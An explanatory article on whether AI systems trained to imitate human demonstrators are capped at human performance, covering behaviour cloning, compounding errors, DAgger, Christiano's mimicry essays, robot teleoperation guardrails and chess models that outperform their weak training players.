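# Performance ceilings of AI systems trained to imitate human demonstrators

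## What is imitation training, and what could "capped at human level" mean?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a task from records of someone doing it. It goes back to the late 1980s and ALVINN, a self-driving system that turned camera images directly into control commands. Engineers now use it for robots and game-playing programs, and language models begin with a form of it when they learn to predict text that people wrote.

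Some AI safety researchers, who work to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, would like to build powerful systems mainly by training them to imitate people, because a good copy of a person should want what the person wants. The worry is that the copy could do only what the person can do. Whether that is true depends largely on how the limit is defined.

### How a network learns to copy

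Chess is a convenient example because people have recorded millions of games and a strong engine can grade every move. In *Chessformer*, Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) trained a network called Maia-3 on fast games people played on the website Lichess between January 2023 and July 2025. The network takes a board position, the seven positions before it and both players' ratings, and gives each possible move a probability. A rule like this, which assigns probabilities to the possible actions in each situation, is called a policy. The people who played the games are the demonstrators, though in other work the demonstrator may be a program.

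Behaviour cloning means training a policy to predict what the demonstrators did. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, derives the usual loss function, the quantity that training tries to make small, by asking how probable the recorded actions would be under the policy. Say the data hold M pairs, each a position sᵢ and the move aᵢ that someone played in it, and write θ for the network's adjustable numbers. If the pairs are independent, the probability of all the moves together is the product of the M separate probabilities π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ). Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum and leaves the best θ where it was. Flipping the sign and averaging then gives the cross-entropy loss:

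L(θ) = −(1/M) Σᵢ ln π(aᵢ | sᵢ, θ)

A recorded move that had probability 0.5 under the policy adds 0.69 to the sum, and one that had probability 0.01 adds 4.6. Training changes θ in small steps, one batch of positions at a time, in whichever direction lowers the loss.

This formula does not measure whether a move wins. Suppose that in a position common in the data, 60% of players capture a pawn, which loses, and 40% retreat, which wins. A policy reaches the lowest possible average loss, 0.67, by capturing 60% of the time. A policy that retreats 99% of the time, and so nearly always wins, has an average loss of 2.77.

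Reinforcement learning drops the recorded moves and trains on results. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, write its objective as

J(θ) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ rₜ ]

where rₜ is the reward at step t, γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and the average runs over games that the policy itself plays. With a reward for winning, training would push the policy in the example towards the retreat, provided it tried the retreat often enough for the difference to show.

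A trained policy gives each move a probability, but there are several ways to use these probabilities to pick a move. Sampling at a temperature (T) of 1 draws moves with exactly the probabilities that the network gives. A lower temperature sharpens the probabilities by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling them to add up to one. At T = 0.5, the 60/40 split becomes roughly 69/31, and near zero the policy always takes its most probable move (in this position, the losing capture). Maia-3's most probable move matches the human's 57.1% of the time. That figure measures similarity to human play, and a better chess player could easily score lower on it.

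The cross-entropy loss also works with teachers other than people. In distillation, one model learns to reproduce the outputs of a slower or larger system. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, distinguish distillation from imitation by what the learner sees. At a crossroads, an imitator learns from "turn right", and a distilled model from "80% right, 20% left". Monroe and colleagues did something close to distillation with the same network design when they trained it for Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, on move distributions that engine search had produced in self-play. The design added over 100 points to the engine's rating, on a scale where the strongest humans stand near 3000, and versions of it beat the perennial champion Stockfish in tournaments. Supervised learning thus produced a humanlike player in one case and part of a superhuman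 engine in the other. Copying does not in itself impose a human ceiling, so if there is one, it has to come from the human data and how people use them.

### Base models and fine-tuning

For a language model, the demonstrators are everyone whose writing is in the training data. A model trained only to predict the next token of that text is called a base model. Supervised fine-tuning continues training the model with the same loss on a smaller, selected set of demonstrations, such as good answers that people wrote for this purpose.

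Chess researchers use much the same approach to copy one person rather than a crowd. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (2025) starts from Maia-2, an earlier network trained on a population of players, and adapts it to an individual's habits. According to *Matilda* (2026), tuning the original Maia to single players gained 4 to 5 percentage points of accuracy but needed at least 5,000 games from each. With about 1,000 games, the untuned model often predicted the player better than the tuned one. A newer method, Maia4All, needs about 20 games per player.

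Developers of language models usually add reinforcement learning after imitation training. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) described all the leading language models of the time as reinforcement-learning agents with a penalty for departing from a purely predictive base model. A chatbot's abilities are therefore poor evidence of what imitation alone can achieve, unless we can tell which stage of training produced them.

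### Which humans, and better at what?

"Human level" can refer to at least four things, and they lie far apart:

- The average demonstrator. For a network that takes ratings as an input, this is the typical player at the chosen rating.
- The best demonstrator, meaning the strongest player anywhere in the data. A system could do better than the average demonstrator and still be nowhere near this.
- One person with unlimited time, who might spend a year on a single position, keep notes and check every line.
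- All of humanity working together, dividing up the work and finding out things that nobody has yet written down.

Dziwniel and Lu (2026), in *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, measured how time affects play by comparing human moves with an engine's best move. Players lost an average of 0.60 pawns per move when they had more than half their time left, and 1.36 when they had less than 5%. Dziwniel and Lu then trained a network that takes the clock as an input, and sampled its moves at temperature 1. On boards where real players were in time trouble, the players blundered 11.6% of the time and the network 11.4%. With a comfortable clock on the same boards, the network's blunder rate fell to 9.0%. So a copy can, to some extent, stand in for the same people with more time, but only if the data include people who had that much time, and nobody on Lichess takes, for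 example, a year over a move.

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) places the outer limit at what any conceivable human could do. A model that predicts people could in principle produce work that no human in its data could have produced, because it might predict that more capable humans will exist under some condition.

All of this concerns output quality, but a system can also be better by being faster, cheaper or broader. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that an imitator is not generally meant to beat its expert on solution quality, but it needs no expert present when it runs, can be much quicker than a slow algorithm it learned from, and can sometimes handle larger problems than that algorithm could. Maia-3 is an example of breadth, because one network imitates both beginners and experts. Greater speed can sometimes also let a system produce something its demonstrator could not.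 Many fast copies of a competent engineer, for example, might finish a design that the engineer could not finish in a lifetime. Maia-3, however, computes its move in one pass without searching ahead, so a faster chip would only produce the same move sooner.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The claim that imitation stops at human level may mean only that the training objective is satisfied there. That is true, because the formula shows that once the policy matches the demonstrators' probabilities, the loss cannot fall further, and nothing in training favours a better move. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a research agenda for training AI systems to do what their users want, states that even a perfect imitator performs only as well as its source. The same passage adds that an imitator could still get superhuman results by carrying out human actions faster and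 more consistently. The source is whatever mixture of people produced the data, so this argument does not establish which of the four levels applies.

A further claim is that the data hold nothing beyond human level. Chess records show who won as well as which moves people thought good, and Maia-3 has a second output that learns to predict the result from the position. Over millions of games, the results could reveal that a popular move loses, even if none of the people who played it noticed. Different players also make different mistakes, which gives a model one way to outperform each of them. But the records have limits. Maia-3 builds its rating input by interpolating between 0 and 5000, so a user could ask it to play like someone rated 4000, even though no recorded human game shows how such a person moves.

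The strongest version of the claim is that the trained system cannot exceed human level. Real networks never reach the exact minimum of the loss, so this has to be tested by experiment, and their errors do not always make them weaker. Dziwniel and Lu also trained a network without clock information. In time trouble, it blundered on 9.5% of positions, against 11.6% for the humans it was copying. It apparently played better than they did because it imitated them less accurately, averaging over rushed and unrushed play. With plenty of time on the clock, it played worse than the humans.

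An imitator can also fall short of its demonstrator because it lacks information the demonstrator has. In *FetchMan* (2026), a simulated humanoid robot learned to pick up objects by copying a scripted controller. Going from 5,000 to 150,000 demonstrations left the robot on a plateau below the controller's performance, which the paper calls an "imitation ceiling". The controller used an internal counter to switch between phases of its script, and the robot could not observe that counter however many examples it saw. Reinforcement learning then took the robot past the plateau. This is good evidence of a ceiling for one robot copying one program, but weak evidence about systems that imitate people.

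*Conditioning Predictive Models* states its view more cautiously, saying there is "no reason to believe" that pure imitation would generalise beyond the people imitated. This is a much weaker claim than a proof that it cannot. A model can satisfy the training objective at human level even if the data contain information that would support higher performance, and a particular training run may not extract that information.

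### Why the ceiling matters for AI safety

Imitation is attractive because a good enough copy of well-meaning people should also be well-meaning. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* makes this argument, with the caveat that much of human thinking shows up poorly in human actions. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue that even very advanced imitators of humans would probably not cause human extinction. They answer six opposing arguments, most of which involve some subroutine inside the imitator going wrong.

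A formal result supports this optimism. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) studies an imitator that can ask the demonstrator what to do, and does so less and less often. The paper proves that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge throughout, its probability under the imitator also has an upper bound. This is reassuring when the event is a catastrophe, but the theorem also applies to a brilliant discovery that the demonstrator would almost never have made. To the extent that the bound is tight, it limits what the imitator can achieve as well as the harm it can do.

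A cap at human level matters partly because other developers are also building AI. In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, Hubinger (2020) notes that doing nothing is quite safe but unacceptable as a plan, and therefore assesses each proposal's competitiveness as well as its alignment. Training competitiveness is whether a team with a reasonable lead could use the training method without losing that lead. Performance competitiveness is whether the finished system could do the work that people want advanced AI for. One of the 11 proposals trains a model towards HCH, an idealised tree of humans consulting one another. Its performance competitiveness depends on what the whole tree could do, which may be far more than one person can.

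The overview's abstract presents the distinction between the two kinds of competitiveness as new, and this sense of "performance competitiveness" comes from the overview, but the wording is slightly older. Two months earlier, on 30 March 2020, Kokotajlo (2020) called a system "performance-competitive" in *Three kinds of competitiveness* to the extent that its ability at the relevant tasks compares with that of rival systems, and distinguished this from cost and from how soon anyone could build it. A commenter who had been using "objective competitiveness" for a similar idea wondered about switching to "performance competitiveness".

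People disagree about how high the ceiling needs to be. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* judged that imitation was unlikely to stay competitive in the longer term, but that it might be good enough to produce research assistants who could help with other, safer designs. In the discussion under *Three Kinds of Competitiveness*, one commenter understood the goal of a related scheme to be a system that can do anything useful "a human with a lot of time can do". A reply argued that this was well short of superintelligence but sufficient as a stepping stone. The commenter agreed that even a narrow program for predicting stock prices might beat such a human by exploiting causal relations that are very hard to find. The commenter still thought that with trillions of safe systems at that human's level, humanity would probably be "out of the woods".

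## Why might a copy be no better than the person it copies?

The case for a ceiling is clearest when there is only one demonstrator. The mistakes of many demonstrators may partly cancel out, but a system trained to imitate one person has only that person's choices to learn from.

### A perfect copy earns the same reward

Suppose that in some situation the demonstrator takes action a with probability p(a), and the copy takes it with probability q(a). With unlimited data, the average cross-entropy loss in that situation is

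−Σₐ p(a) ln q(a) = −Σₐ p(a) ln p(a) + Σₐ p(a) ln [p(a)/q(a)]

The first term on the right depends only on the demonstrator, so training cannot change it. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much the two sets of probabilities differ. It is never negative, because ln x ≤ x − 1 and therefore

Σₐ p(a) ln [q(a)/p(a)] ≤ Σₐ [q(a) − p(a)] = 0

The divergence is zero only if p and q agree on every action, so that is where the loss is lowest.

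A perfect copy takes each action with the same probability as the demonstrator would in the same situation. If each acts for T steps, the probability of any particular episode is the product of the probabilities of its actions and of the world's responses to them. The world responds in the same way to both, so every possible episode is as probable with the copy acting as with the demonstrator, and the expected reward is the same. This holds for any reward, such as the number of chess games won or theorems proved.

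A close copy cannot score much higher or lower than its demonstrator on average. If the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1, and the KL divergence between the two averages κ per step, Pinsker's inequality implies that their expected total rewards over T steps differ by at most T√(Tκ/2). Over 100 steps, a κ of 0.0001 allows a gap of about 7 points out of 100. A κ of 0.01 allows a gap of about 71, so a rough copy has room to beat its demonstrator, as the chess network without a clock apparently did in Dziwniel and Lu's experiment. But more data, a larger network and longer training all tend to bring the copy's performance closer to the person's, so the ceiling gets firmer as the technology improves.

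The equality also depends on sampling at temperature 1. With two options, a copy sampled at a temperature near zero almost always picks the option the person picks more often, so it does better than the person where the person is usually right and worse where the person is usually wrong.

### How small errors grow

An imperfect copy can also do much worse than the original, especially on long tasks. For example, a good driver stays near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of getting back from the edge. A copy that drifts a little ends up in situations that are rare in its training data, where it is more likely to make another mistake.

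*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) shows that the extra penalty a copy incurs, compared with its demonstrator, can grow with the square of the task's length. Suppose each step carries a penalty between 0 and 1, and the copy differs from the demonstrator with probability ε per step, averaged over the situations the demonstrator gets into. Until its first mistake, the copy is still in situations the demonstrator might have reached, and the probability that it makes a mistake within T steps is at most Tε. After a mistake it could end up in any situation, and at worst it incurs the full penalty on all T steps. The expected extra penalty is therefore at most Tε × T, or T²ε.

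With an error rate of 1% and 100 steps, this bound allows up to 100 extra mistakes. A policy that gets every step wrong also makes 100 mistakes, so the bound rules nothing out. If one mistake did not lead to others, the expected number of extra mistakes would be only 1.

A bound this loose might just reflect a crude proof, but Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that some problems really do show quadratic growth. They give a formula from an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the one before. In training it always sees the correct previous item, and in use it sees its own last output. The formula is what one gets if a wrong output leads to further wrong outputs until a second error happens to cancel the first. For ε = 1%, it gives these numbers:

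| Steps | Mistakes if errors do not compound | Mistakes in Kääriäinen's example | The bound T²ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 29 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 476 | 10,000 |

At 1,000 steps the program is wrong nearly half the time, which for a choice between two values is no better than guessing.

### Asking the demonstrator again

DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation, is the method that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed as a repair. It begins with ordinary behaviour cloning and then repeats a loop:

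1. Let the current copy act, and record the situations it gets into.
2. Ask the demonstrator what they would have done in each of those situations.
3. Add the answers to all the earlier data and train a new copy on the whole set.

The copy's mistakes determine which examples it is trained on next. After enough rounds, the data cover the places the copy actually goes, including the edge of the lane.

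How much the guarantee improves depends on u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If the copy's error rate is ε in the situations it reaches itself, its extra cost is at most uTε. For a driver who can quickly steer back, u is small, and with u = 1 the extra cost in the example above is at most 1 instead of 100. If the wrong action sends the car over a cliff, the demonstrator cannot undo it, so u can be as large as T and the bound is again quadratic in T.

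Ross and colleagues tested imitation learning on the racing game Super Tux Kart, where a person demonstrated the steering on a track that floats in space. The policy trained by plain behavioral cloning did not improve as they collected more laps, because the laps were nearly all alike and none showed the person recovering from a mistake. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell off the track after 5 rounds of training, and never did after 15.

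They also trained a controller for Super Mario Bros., with a planning program as the demonstrator. The program always jumped well before an obstacle, so its demonstrations never showed Mario standing right against one, and Mario often got stuck there under the cloned controller. DAgger fixed this and raised Mario's average distance to about 3,000 on stages 4,200 to 4,300 long.

This is good evidence that compounding errors are a real problem and that more demonstrations of the same kind may not solve it. But every label DAgger collects is still the demonstrator's own choice, so even if the method works perfectly, it produces a perfect copy with the same expected reward as the demonstrator. DAgger also needs the demonstrator to be available throughout training, and it has to let a flawed copy act to reveal where it goes wrong.

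Plain behaviour cloning can sometimes avoid the quadratic penalty without any of this. In 2024, Foster and colleagues showed that the cross-entropy loss is enough if the total reward is bounded and the set of policies the learner can choose from is not too complex and includes the demonstrator's own. Suppose, for example, that the demonstrator never acts at random and the learner picks from a million fixed rules, including the demonstrator's. A rule that departs from the demonstrator somewhere in a share δ of episodes will survive a check against n recorded episodes with probability (1 − δ)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−δn). With 1,000 episodes, the chance that any rule with δ above 1.7% survives is less than 5%, so the learner almost certainly ends up with a rule that departs from the demonstrator in at most 1.7% of episodes. Even if it earns nothing in those episodes, it loses on average at most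 1.7 out of 100 in a 100-step task, and 17 out of 1,000 in a 1,000-step task.

As a fraction of what is at stake, this does not grow with the length of the task. It is consistent with Ross and Bagnell's theorem, because a longer recorded episode also has more steps to learn from, so the error rate per step need not stay at 1% as T increases. Foster and colleagues also found that, without further assumptions, interactive methods such as DAgger cannot improve on this in general. (If the demonstrator's choices are partly random, the guarantee gets better more slowly as data accumulate.)

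I take this to mean that compounding errors are a weaker argument for a ceiling than they first appear. They can make a copy worse than its demonstrator, but engineers can reduce them with more or better-chosen data, and the bounds do not rule out a better copy. The harder problem is the condition that the policies available to the learner include the demonstrator's.

### What the copy cannot see or do

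*Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) uses the term "expert realizability" for the condition that a learner can copy its demonstrator perfectly, and notes that much earlier theory assumes it. If it holds, the learner needs only more data and computation to match the demonstrator. In practice a perfect copy is often impossible, partly because the learner and the demonstrator observe different things, as when a self-driving car's sensors differ from a human driver's senses.

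The equality proved above can fail when the copy lacks information that the demonstrator has. For example, a driver might pull over whenever there is a siren, which happens on one occasion in ten, while the copy has cameras but no microphone. The copy minimizes its cross-entropy loss by pulling over at random 10% of the time. It then ignores 90% of sirens and stops needlessly on 10% of the other occasions, so it is wrong 18% of the time, while the driver is never wrong. More recordings from the same cameras would not change this. In *FetchMan*, a robot that could not observe its demonstrator's internal counter had the same difficulty.

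A copy may also be unable to do the reasoning behind the demonstrator's choices. The program that demonstrated how to play Super Mario Bros. could read the game's internal state and simulate the exact result of each action. The learner had to choose buttons by applying a simple linear rule to features of the screen and its recent history. Similarly, a person who spends ten minutes calculating a chess move leaves a record of only the move, and a network that answers in a single pass must find it without that calculation. Recording the person's reasoning would help, but only with the part that the person can put into words.

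Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, turned this into a more general objection in *Against mimicry*, an essay on the website Arbital. The essay considers a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do in a situation and does it. This is appealing because the copycat should never do anything the user would not do. But people and machines are good at different things. A machine that is superhuman in many ways may still be unable to match a person exactly in others, and then it is not obvious what the closest imitation is.

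In Christiano's example, a person stacks blocks in about three seconds, succeeding 95% of the time and otherwise knocking the pile over. A robot imitating the person takes ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. Under many natural definitions of the best imitation, the robot should knock the blocks over every time. The person never stacks that slowly, so an observer could always tell the robot's stacking from the person's, whereas knocking the blocks over matches what the person does 5% of the time.

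The cross-entropy loss leads to much the same place if we apply it to these three outcomes. Suppose that the robot can manage a fast success at most 1% of the time. The loss is

−0.95 ln q(fast success) − 0.05 ln q(failure)

and slow success does not appear in it at all. The lowest loss comes from putting 1% on fast success and the remaining 99% on failure. A real network that predicts one small movement at a time might not fail so neatly, so I would not read this as a forecast about robots. It does show that "as close as possible to the person" and "as good as possible at the task" can come apart badly once an exact copy is out of reach.

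In *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, Christiano suggests a partial solution, in which the person tries to be easy to imitate. Hugh is a human, Arthur is the AI system in training, and Eva is another AI system that guesses which of them produced a piece of work. Hugh must always complete the task, but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur. Arthur is rewarded only for passing as Hugh. Since Eva can tell success from failure, Arthur cannot keep fooling Eva without completing the task. With the blocks, Hugh could slow down to ten seconds, which would give Arthur a successful method to copy.

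The scheme can teach Arthur whatever lies in the "intersection" of the two players' abilities. The intersection fails at a task if Eva can learn to divide the ways of doing it into two groups, one that Hugh cannot learn to use and one that Arthur cannot. It can therefore fail at a task that both players can do. For example, if Hugh walks but cannot crawl, and Arthur crawls but cannot walk, each can cross a room, but the intersection cannot, because they share no way of doing it. According to the essay, the intersection may be much weaker than either player. Ordinary mimicry can do even worse, because an ordinary demonstrator does not slow down for the robot.

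If this is right, a copy of one person often cannot reach that person's level, and copying also wastes whatever the machine could have done better. One response is to work out what the person was trying to achieve instead of copying their actions. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from the demonstrations and then trains a policy to score well on it. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that the resulting policy can match or outperform the expert. The robot would be free to stack the blocks slowly. But the system is then maximising a reward that may be slightly wrong, and avoiding that was a large part of the reason for imitating people. Christiano regarded maximisation as a sensible fallback but still thought it worth trying to fix direct imitation.

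### Tasks that people cannot demonstrate

All of this assumes that the demonstrator can do the task. Engineers often collect robot data by teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot remotely, and some tasks are too delicate to do this way. *Learning Beyond What Humans Can Demonstrate* (Song, Mittal and Jain, 2026) tests three: carrying a plate of eight small tomatoes with two robot arms, passing a marker from one gripper to the other and standing it upright, and pouring wine into a glass held by a robot hand. With an ordinary virtual-reality interface, the operator succeeded at the marker task once in ten attempts and failed all ten attempts at each of the other two.

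GLIDE adjusts the operator's commands before the robot carries them out. A coding agent, an AI system that writes software, reads a description of the task and the teleoperation code, works out what is likely to go wrong, and writes rules called "guardrails" for adjusting the commands. For the plate, one rule limits the height difference between the two arms. After the operator makes ten attempts, the agent studies the videos and logs and rewrites the rules. In one round with the marker, the robot got it upright in nine of the ten attempts but knocked it over while letting go. The agent then added a separate release phase, in which the hand holds still as the fingers open and may afterwards move only slowly upwards.

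Song and colleagues then trained a policy on the filtered commands that the robot had actually executed. Each result below is a success rate over ten trials for a policy trained on successful and failed attempts together.

| Who controls the robot | Tomato plate | Marker | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Person with guardrails written by a human expert | 20% | 60% | 60% |
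| Person with GLIDE's best guardrails | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Trained policy with the same GLIDE guardrails | 70% | 60% | 60% |
| The same policy without guardrails | 0% | 40% | 40% |

With only ten trials, the difference between 60% and 90% could easily be chance, though the difference between 0% and 70% is hard to explain that way. The 70% to 90% figures are also slightly inflated, because Song and colleagues picked the best of three rounds of guardrails using the same success rates they report.

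The robot did better than the person working alone, and even without guardrails, its policy beat the unaided operator on two of the three tasks. But the policy learned from the filtered commands, so it was imitating a person and a program working together, and it did not outperform that pair on any task. I think GLIDE moved the ceiling by replacing the demonstrator rather than breaking through it. The additional skill came from the agent's knowledge and several rounds of trial and error. Some of that skill never entered the network, since removing the guardrails cut the plate policy from 70% to 0%.

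The original ceiling was also low. Most people can carry a plate of tomatoes with their own hands, but doing it through robot arms was harder, partly because small differences between the two handheld controllers tilted the plate. "Human level" in this experiment therefore means what a person can do through a particular headset and pair of robot arms, so the result is little evidence about tasks that no person can do.

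Christiano had anticipated the general approach in *Against mimicry*. He describes the copycat as imitating a user who operates the AI by remote control, and suggests that if the user is bad at a task, the AI could instead imitate the user working with another AI's help. This weakens the original safety argument for imitation, because a copy of a human-machine team can inherit faults from the machine as well as motives from the human. A rule that keeps a plate level is easy to inspect, but an assistant that contributes judgement or plans, the kind of help that would raise the ceiling most, would be much harder to check.

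## How can a model trained on many people outperform each of them?

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) worked out when a model can score higher than every individual demonstrator in its training data, which they call transcendence. They tested the idea on chess. Having many demonstrators is not enough for transcendence to occur.

### A faithful copy of a crowd is only average

Suppose that k people supply the data, and that person i plays move y in position x with probability fᵢ(y | x). If every position is equally likely to come from any of them, the cross-entropy loss is lowest for the policy that averages their probabilities:

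f̄(y | x) = (1/k) Σᵢ fᵢ(y | x)

Each move has a reward r(x, y), and R(f) is the average reward that a policy f earns over some set of test positions. The model transcends its demonstrators if its R is greater than the largest of R(f₁), …, R(fₖ).

A model that samples at temperature 1 cannot do this. Its expected reward in a position is the sum of f̄(y | x) r(x, y) over all moves. This is linear in the probabilities, so averaging the probabilities averages the rewards:

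R(f̄) = (1/k) Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

A model that copies several players equally finds the best move at their average rate, which can't exceed the best player's rate. If three players find it in 50%, 60% and 70% of positions, the model finds it in 60%, so copying only the best player would have been better.

The proof covers moves scored one at a time, but as with a copy of one person, the result also holds for whole games, provided the model's input includes all earlier moves in the game.

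### Voting at low temperature

Lowering the sampling temperature makes a model favour its most probable move, so its expected performance is no longer just the average of its demonstrators'. Suppose a single player finds the best move 60% of the time in every position and otherwise picks a bad one. A model that copies this player exactly will find the best move 60% of the time at temperature 1, but almost always when the temperature is close to zero.

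Zhang and colleagues prove this for a demonstrator who plays a random move with probability ρ and the best move otherwise. The result holds even when the demonstrator mostly plays at random. With ρ = 0.9 and 30 legal moves, the demonstrator plays the best move with probability 0.13 and each other move with probability 0.03, so the copy's most likely move is still the best one.

However, "60%" could also describe a player who always finds the best move in 60% of positions and always misses it in the rest. A copy of this player finds it in 60% of positions at any temperature, because lowering the temperature removes inconsistency but doesn't add knowledge the player never had.

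Other players can supply it. Imagine 101 players of this second kind, in positions with two plausible moves. Each player knows the right move in 60% of positions, and which positions those are is independent from player to player. The copy's top choice is the move that most of the players make, so it is right whenever at least 51 of them are:

Σⱼ C(101, j) · 0.6ʲ · 0.4¹⁰¹⁻ʲ ≈ 0.98, summing over j from 51 to 101

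The copy is right in 60% of positions at temperature 1 and in about 98% at temperatures near zero, although no player does better than 60%. Voting among several answers from one language model relies on the same effect. But if each player were right in only 40% of positions, the majority would be right in about 2%.

When there are more than two moves to choose from, the best move needs only more votes than any other, not a majority. Zhang and Malach (2024), in a blog post also called *Transcendence*, illustrate this with two players who each favour a different bad move. Suppose each plays their own bad move 55% of the time and the best move 45% of the time. Averaged across the two players, each bad move has a probability of 27.5% and the best move 45%. Near temperature zero, a model that imitates both players would therefore always play the best move, even though a model that imitates only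 one would always play that player's bad move.

Zhang and colleagues prove that if a model beats the best demonstrator by always taking the top choice (temperature zero), it also does so at every temperature below some positive threshold. If it doesn't beat the best demonstrator at temperature zero, no such threshold exists.

### Chess models trained on weak players

To test the theory, Zhang and colleagues trained several networks on human games from Lichess, capping player ratings at 1000, 1300 or 1500. These networks, called ChessFormer, have 50 million parameters each and are unrelated to the Chessformer design behind Maia-3. They learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or shown the board. A model that failed five times to produce a legal move lost the game.

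Each model played 300 games against three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of roughly 1500. By the usual rating formula, a player rated 1450 should score about 93% against one rated 1000, so the first model was much stronger than any player in its data. At higher temperatures the advantage disappeared, as the theory predicts. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 also played at about 1500, so it did not outperform the best players in its data at any temperature.

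The improvement came from a small share of positions. Zhang and colleagues took 100 games that the model trained on the weakest data had played near temperature zero, and sampled 100 alternatives to each move at temperature 1. According to Stockfish's evaluation, the low temperature raised the chance of winning by an average of 2.15 percentage points, from 37.8% to about 40%. It made little difference in most positions but added more than 5 points in some. The model also picked the move Stockfish rated best more often, 29.6% of the time instead of 22.6%.

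This fits how weak players tend to lose, by playing reasonably until they make one serious blunder. A player with a 5% chance of a serious blunder on each move gets through only 13% of 40-move games without one. If different players blunder in different positions, a vote among them removes most of the blunders, and the few positions where the vote matters decide many games.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that the third model did not improve on its data because the data were not diverse enough. Random errors may explain most of the difference between players rated 1000 and 1500, but they do not fully explain the difference between players rated 1500 and 2000. In positions that occurred more than 100 times, the researchers found that people's choices varied less as the rating limit rose. This is consistent with their explanation, but they compared only three datasets. Positions that recur so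 often are also mostly openings and endgames, so the measurement misses much of the middle of the game, where many blunders happen.

All three models ended up near 1500. Some later matches suggest that this was because of their training data, and not because a network of this size, playing without a board, can do no better. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) trained a network with 210 million parameters on human games and played it against other public models. It beat the ChessFormer trained on players up to 1500 by an estimated 363 rating points, but beat Chess-GPT by only 166. Chess-GPT is about the same size as ChessFormer and also works from written game records, so a network like ChessFormer can apparently play about 200 points better than ChessFormer did. However, the two training runs may have differed in ways other than the data.

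### The Maia networks

The first sign of this effect in chess came from a project to predict human moves, including the bad ones, at each level of skill. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine networks called Maia, one for each 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1900. Each network was trained on games between players in its band.

Maia 1100 was much stronger than the people it learned from. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives its rating in blitz, games of a few minutes per player, as 1487. In May 2024, its Lichess ratings were 1432 in blitz, 1513 in the slower rapid games and 1582 in classical games. All four ratings are 230 to 380 points above the top of its training band. Zhang and Malach say this observation was the main inspiration for their work.

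In *Introducing Maia, a human-like neural network chess engine*, Anderson, McIlroy and colleagues compare a game against Maia 1100 to playing "a committee of 1100-rated players", whose individual mistakes tend to average out. The project's code repository, *maia chess*, says the networks play above their training level because they make the average move of a player at that level. "Most common move" would be more exact, because users are told to turn search off, which leaves the network playing its top choice, as in low-temperature sampling. If the network instead sampled from the average of the players' move distributions, it would play like an average player.

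Maia 1900, the strongest of the nine networks, shows the opposite result. It learned from players rated in the 1900s, but in April 2026 Lichess listed its blitz rating as 1686, more than 200 points below theirs. Ratings from open play are not a controlled experiment, since people can learn a bot's habits and beat it repeatedly. Even so, the gap between the two networks is large, and it matches the ChessFormer results, in which copying better demonstrators also produced smaller gains.

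This is probably in part because stronger players make fewer scattered mistakes, which leaves fewer for a vote to remove, and because they calculate more, which a single-pass network cannot copy.

### Copies of the strongest players

Badanin's network, a more recent test at the upper end of the rating range, learned from 1.07 billion Lichess games in which both players were rated at least 1800. It always plays its most probable legal move, and it reached 1837 on a scale defined by limited versions of Stockfish. Badanin warns that ratings on this scale are not Lichess ratings, so the score can't be compared directly with the 1800 cutoff.

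Further training on players rated 2200 and above raised the network's rating to 1890, equivalent to scoring about 35% against a Stockfish limited to 2000. Badanin then trained 14 separate copies of this network, each to imitate a famous player, ten current and four historical. None became clearly stronger than the original network, though the players themselves would presumably win most of their games against that Stockfish. The Hikaru Nakamura copy came closest to matching its player's choices, but its rating fell by 40 points. Matching a grandmaster's choices more closely helps a network little if it cannot follow them up as the grandmaster would.

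*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes Allie, a network trained on 91 million human games. Against opponents rated around 2500, the versions without search played well below that level. A version that searched ahead, using only move probabilities and win predictions learned from human games, played at about its opponents' level. So the data contained enough information to support strong play, but imitating moves without search did not produce it.

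There is good evidence that a model trained to imitate low-rated players can outperform all of them. There is no such evidence here for models trained on the best players, which play far worse than the people they imitate.

### Learning from specialists

Outside chess, Zhang and colleagues tested language models with between 163 million and 7 billion parameters on reading-comprehension questions, and found that lower temperatures gave better answers. This supports the idea that low temperature removes errors, but it does not show transcendence, because nobody measured how well the individual people who wrote the training text would have done.

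Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, dealt with this problem by using fictional facts and simulated writers. They took a network of facts with the structure of real data from Wikidata, a public database, and replaced the names with fictional ones. Simulated experts, each with their own mixture of true and false beliefs, then wrote paragraphs about these facts. A language model trained on the paragraphs had to complete facts such as who someone's employer was, and its score could be compared with each expert's.

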